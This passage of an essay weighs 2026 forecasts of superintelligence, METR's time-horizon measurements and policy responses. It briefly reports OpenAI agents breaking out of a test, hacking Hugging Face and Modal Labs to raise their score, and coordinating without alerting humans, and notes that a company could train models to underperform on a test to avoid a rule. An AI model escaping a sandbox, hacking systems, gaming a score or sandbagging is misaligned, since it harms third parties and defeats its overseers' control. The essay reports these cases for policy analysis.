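| Miotti | Prohibit superintelligence | "While we still can" | Arrival of superintelligence (implied) | At the end of 2029 governments can still pass and enforce a ban |
| Aguirre | License companies and halt self-improving AI | "Immediately" | Not stated | At the end of 2029 both steps are still open on much the same terms |

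The first two forecasts assume that nobody slows down. If the companies slow down and 2027 passes quietly, people will argue about whether the slowdown prevented a disaster or the forecasts were wrong, as they argue about whether repairs prevented a disaster from the millennium bug or the danger was exaggerated.

A year without superintelligence would also be only weak evidence against Christiano's estimate. Suppose you find him and a sceptic equally believable, and the sceptic puts the chance of superintelligence within a year of full-speed development at 5%, against his one in three. If that year passes without it, the probability that the sceptic had the better estimate rises only from 50% to 59%. If superintelligence does arrive, the probability that Christiano did rises to 87%. An uneventful decade is much stronger evidence against Musk's "10 years at most".

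### How METR measures progress

The biggest difference from the deadlines of 2000 and 2014 is that those of 2026 rest partly on measurements. Yudkowsky started from a date in a magazine, and Musk from his impressions of companies like DeepMind. The main measurements now come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then let an AI attempt the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

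chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly half. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the AI succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and on 20% of tasks that take 108 hours. The horizon says nothing about how long the AI itself works, which may be minutes.

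In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of human work (about 167 hours) in September 2027. At the older rate, it would take until about June 2028.

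Both dates depend on numbers that are less certain than they look on METR's famous chart. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that people had been timed on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and that the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But an error that large would move the September 2027 date by only about four months, because horizons currently grow by a factor of 2.3 in that time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

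A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that AIs find 30-minute tasks barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the earlier growth easy, but the best models have since passed that range, so it can't explain the recent growth.

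The most serious gap is in work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely on problems with checkable answers, and choosing a research direction doesn't have one. If AI research depends mostly on such judgment, a 167-hour horizon may not be enough to automate it.

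Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to be able to replace a company's programmers. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of their earlier method. They weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

In the autumn METR tried to measure the feared speed-up more directly, by estimating how much AI was already accelerating AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing.

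METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. In August, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had used a model that gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, AI multiplies the speed by only about 1.2 (1.3 to the power 0.8), and the November forecast has much less support.

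Outsiders can't easily check which it is. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. That's a reasonable concern for a company that says it wants everyone to slow down. But it means the public has to trust METR about the speed-up, whereas anybody can download METR's time-horizon data and rerun the analysis, as ErnestScribbler did. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings.

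The AI Futures Project used several methods to turn this into a date. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves.

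None of this measures how long governments have to act. Even a legislator who knew exactly when AI would automate research wouldn't know whether superintelligence would follow in two months or ten years, or whether people could still switch it off.

### What hasn't changed since 2000

Yudkowsky couldn't describe the stages by which nanotechnology would lead to catastrophe. The people setting deadlines in 2026 have thought much harder about the stages by which AI would, but they still have to assume the last one, in which people lose control. They can partly measure how much AI speeds up research, and they have an argument, but no measurement, that faster research leads quickly to superintelligence. The best evidence for the loss of control is an accident.

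When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in the summer, they hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. Tang (2026) writes in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that hundreds of agents worked together and not one tried to alert a human. Amodei says that some sacrificed themselves for the group. No such evidence existed in 2014. It shows that AI agents will break rules together, but not that people couldn't stop a more capable group.

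Many of the warnings still have no date. "While we still can" is no easier to check than von der Leyen's "narrowing window". The July letter is worded so cautiously that it can hardly be wrong, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". Readers have to infer the deadline from Mowshowitz's comment, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that without groundwork "it will be too late". The tools therefore have to exist before anyone needs them, but the signatories do not say how long they take to build.

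The people warning of deadlines also still have a stake in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the leader ahead. David Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture", as he had called Anthropic's earlier ones.

These are good reasons not to let Amodei write the law, which is roughly Karpf's point, but weaker reasons to think he is wrong about the danger. The leading company also has the most sales to lose from a slowdown, and Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, wants OpenAI to stop its algorithm work too. The race better explains why companies ask for rules instead of slowing down, since a company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)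 quotes Altman saying after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Christiano's warning also deserves extra weight because he hasn't always said "soon". In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel summarised his timelines as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His warning therefore has a higher likelihood ratio, as the last section used the term, than one from somebody who has warned every year since 2000.

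### People who expect longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued for years that AI will take longer to transform the economy, debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts can't both look accurate in January 2029. If AI has replaced the best human researchers by then, Erdil's median will look much too late. If companies have developed AI at full speed and still depend on human researchers, the AI Futures Project will have been badly and very publicly wrong. Revenue may give an earlier hint. Patel reasonably asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, although customers can take a long time to find uses for a better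 model.

But even Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance within about two years would justify most of the less demanding precautions on Amodei's list, so the dispute about dates matters mainly for more demanding ones, such as a long pause.

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in October Demis Hassabis put AGI two to three years away, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects and much earlier than Erdil expects. The site archives such statements, so readers in 2029 can check what was said.

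### Give a range

When a forecaster names one year, people remember that year. After months of misunderstanding, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A title that gave the range would have been less striking but would have made the note unnecessary.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a better forecast in early 2026. She guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A few weeks later a new model reached about 12 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. According to AI Productivity, she then predicted more than 100 hours by the end of the year, though she warned that the measure starts to become unreliable at that length.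 METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but her first range looks right and her revised forecast looks much too high.

A range also helps people prepare. A minister who hears "2027" may do nothing once 2028 begins, while one who hears "probably between 2027 and 2035, and most likely early in that period" has reason to start now and continue after 2027.

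### Tie the action to something people can see

A rule that takes effect when something happens can't start too early because someone predicted the wrong date. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would begin when a company has a much stronger model, so it would have almost no downside if progress stalls. People writing a rule for 2027 alone would have to guess when that model will arrive.

With fast growth, though, the trigger has to come very early. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about eighteen months after the legislature passed it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 32-fold in eighteen months. Legislators who wanted such a law in force before models could do five months of human work would have to pass it when models could do about 27 hours of work, which is roughly what they can do now. If time horizons doubled every 7 months, as they did earlier, they would grow about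 sixfold, and legislators could wait until models could do nearly a month of work.

Etzioni's canaries failed for this reason. It is better to pass the law in advance and let a regulator bring it into force when an independent tester reports that models have reached a stated level. The tester should use more than one measure, because a company can train its models to do well on a single test, or badly if it wants to avoid the rule.

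### Prefer steps that pay off anyway

Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, was responding to the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". She recommended using small models for everyday jobs, keeping the freedom to switch between suppliers, and having more than one person in the room where AI works. These measures won't stop a superintelligence, but people who follow her advice will have lost very little if the researcher's deadline is wrong by fifty years.

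We can sort the bigger proposals in the same way. Companies would gain from better protection against spies even if superintelligence were impossible. Evaluators inside companies would find ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones, and Anthropic has already let some in. Even the tools for slowing AI would give governments a choice they don't have now, without making them use it. By contrast, the Singularity Institute's 2010 target favoured rushing to build superintelligence, which would have been a terrible idea if the date was wrong, as it was.

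### Ask for more evidence when a mistake would be costly

Amodei complained in January that people who were worried about AI in 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them" (Amodei, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*). By September he wanted a slowdown too. He said that studying the models of 2023 for signs of misalignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria, but that current models were an almost endless source of insight, so an extra year or two would be worth far more now. This is a reasonable explanation for changing his mind.

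It's less obvious which of the 2026 proposals have large downsides. A pause on algorithm work does considerable harm from the first day, since it delays useful medicines and products as well as dangerous models, but governments can lift it after six months. A ban on superintelligence would itself stop nobody for over a decade if Erdil is right that nobody can build one before 2040, though it sounds more drastic than a pause. How much harm the ban does depends on how legislators define superintelligence. If they set the threshold too low, as some campaigners did with 10^23 operations, they will ban many harmless things.

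The same standard applies to continuing development. Nobody can un-build a superintelligence that has escaped, so a company that wants to automate its own research should have to offer stronger evidence than a critic who wants it to wait three months. People who say "you can't prove the danger is near" usually forget that the burden of proof can also fall on those who want to continue.

### Which work to do first

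People who agree about the date can still disagree about what to do with the time before it. In a 2014 essay, "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk", the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the value of an hour of work depends on how far off the danger is.

Ord's main reason to wait was that people decades away from a danger see it less clearly and may work on the wrong problem. Amodei made the same argument in his remark about bacteria. But some work is better done early. A field's direction is easier to correct before thousands of people have joined it. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and those who recruit others early may multiply the work done later. So it makes sense to set the field's direction, train and recruit early on, and to leave most of the detailed work on particular systems until those systems are close.

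An invented example shows how the best use of a researcher's time depends on when the danger arrives. An alignment researcher can spend all her time on research, or spend the first year recruiting two students, who will be ready to work three years from now. If the danger arrives in ten years, recruiting gives 23 years of work in total (9 of her own and 7 from each student), against 10 if she works alone. If it arrives in two years, recruiting leaves her with one year of work instead of two, and the students are not yet ready to contribute. Recruiting produces more work only if the danger is more than three and a half years away.

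She should do the research if she goes by the AI Futures Project's forecast, and recruit if she goes by Erdil's median. If she thinks the two-year and ten-year cases are equally likely, recruiting gives 12 years of work on average and research alone gives 6. But this average counts every year equally, and very few people will have been ready in the two-year case, so her second year might matter more than several of the students' years would in the ten-year case.

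The field as a whole can prepare for both short and long timelines, which is easier than predicting which is right. Researchers who know the current models should probably study them now, because that work is useful either way and can't wait if timelines are short. Universities should keep training students, because a doctoral programme that closes in 2026 on the expectation of AGI within two years will be badly missed in 2035 if that expectation is wrong.
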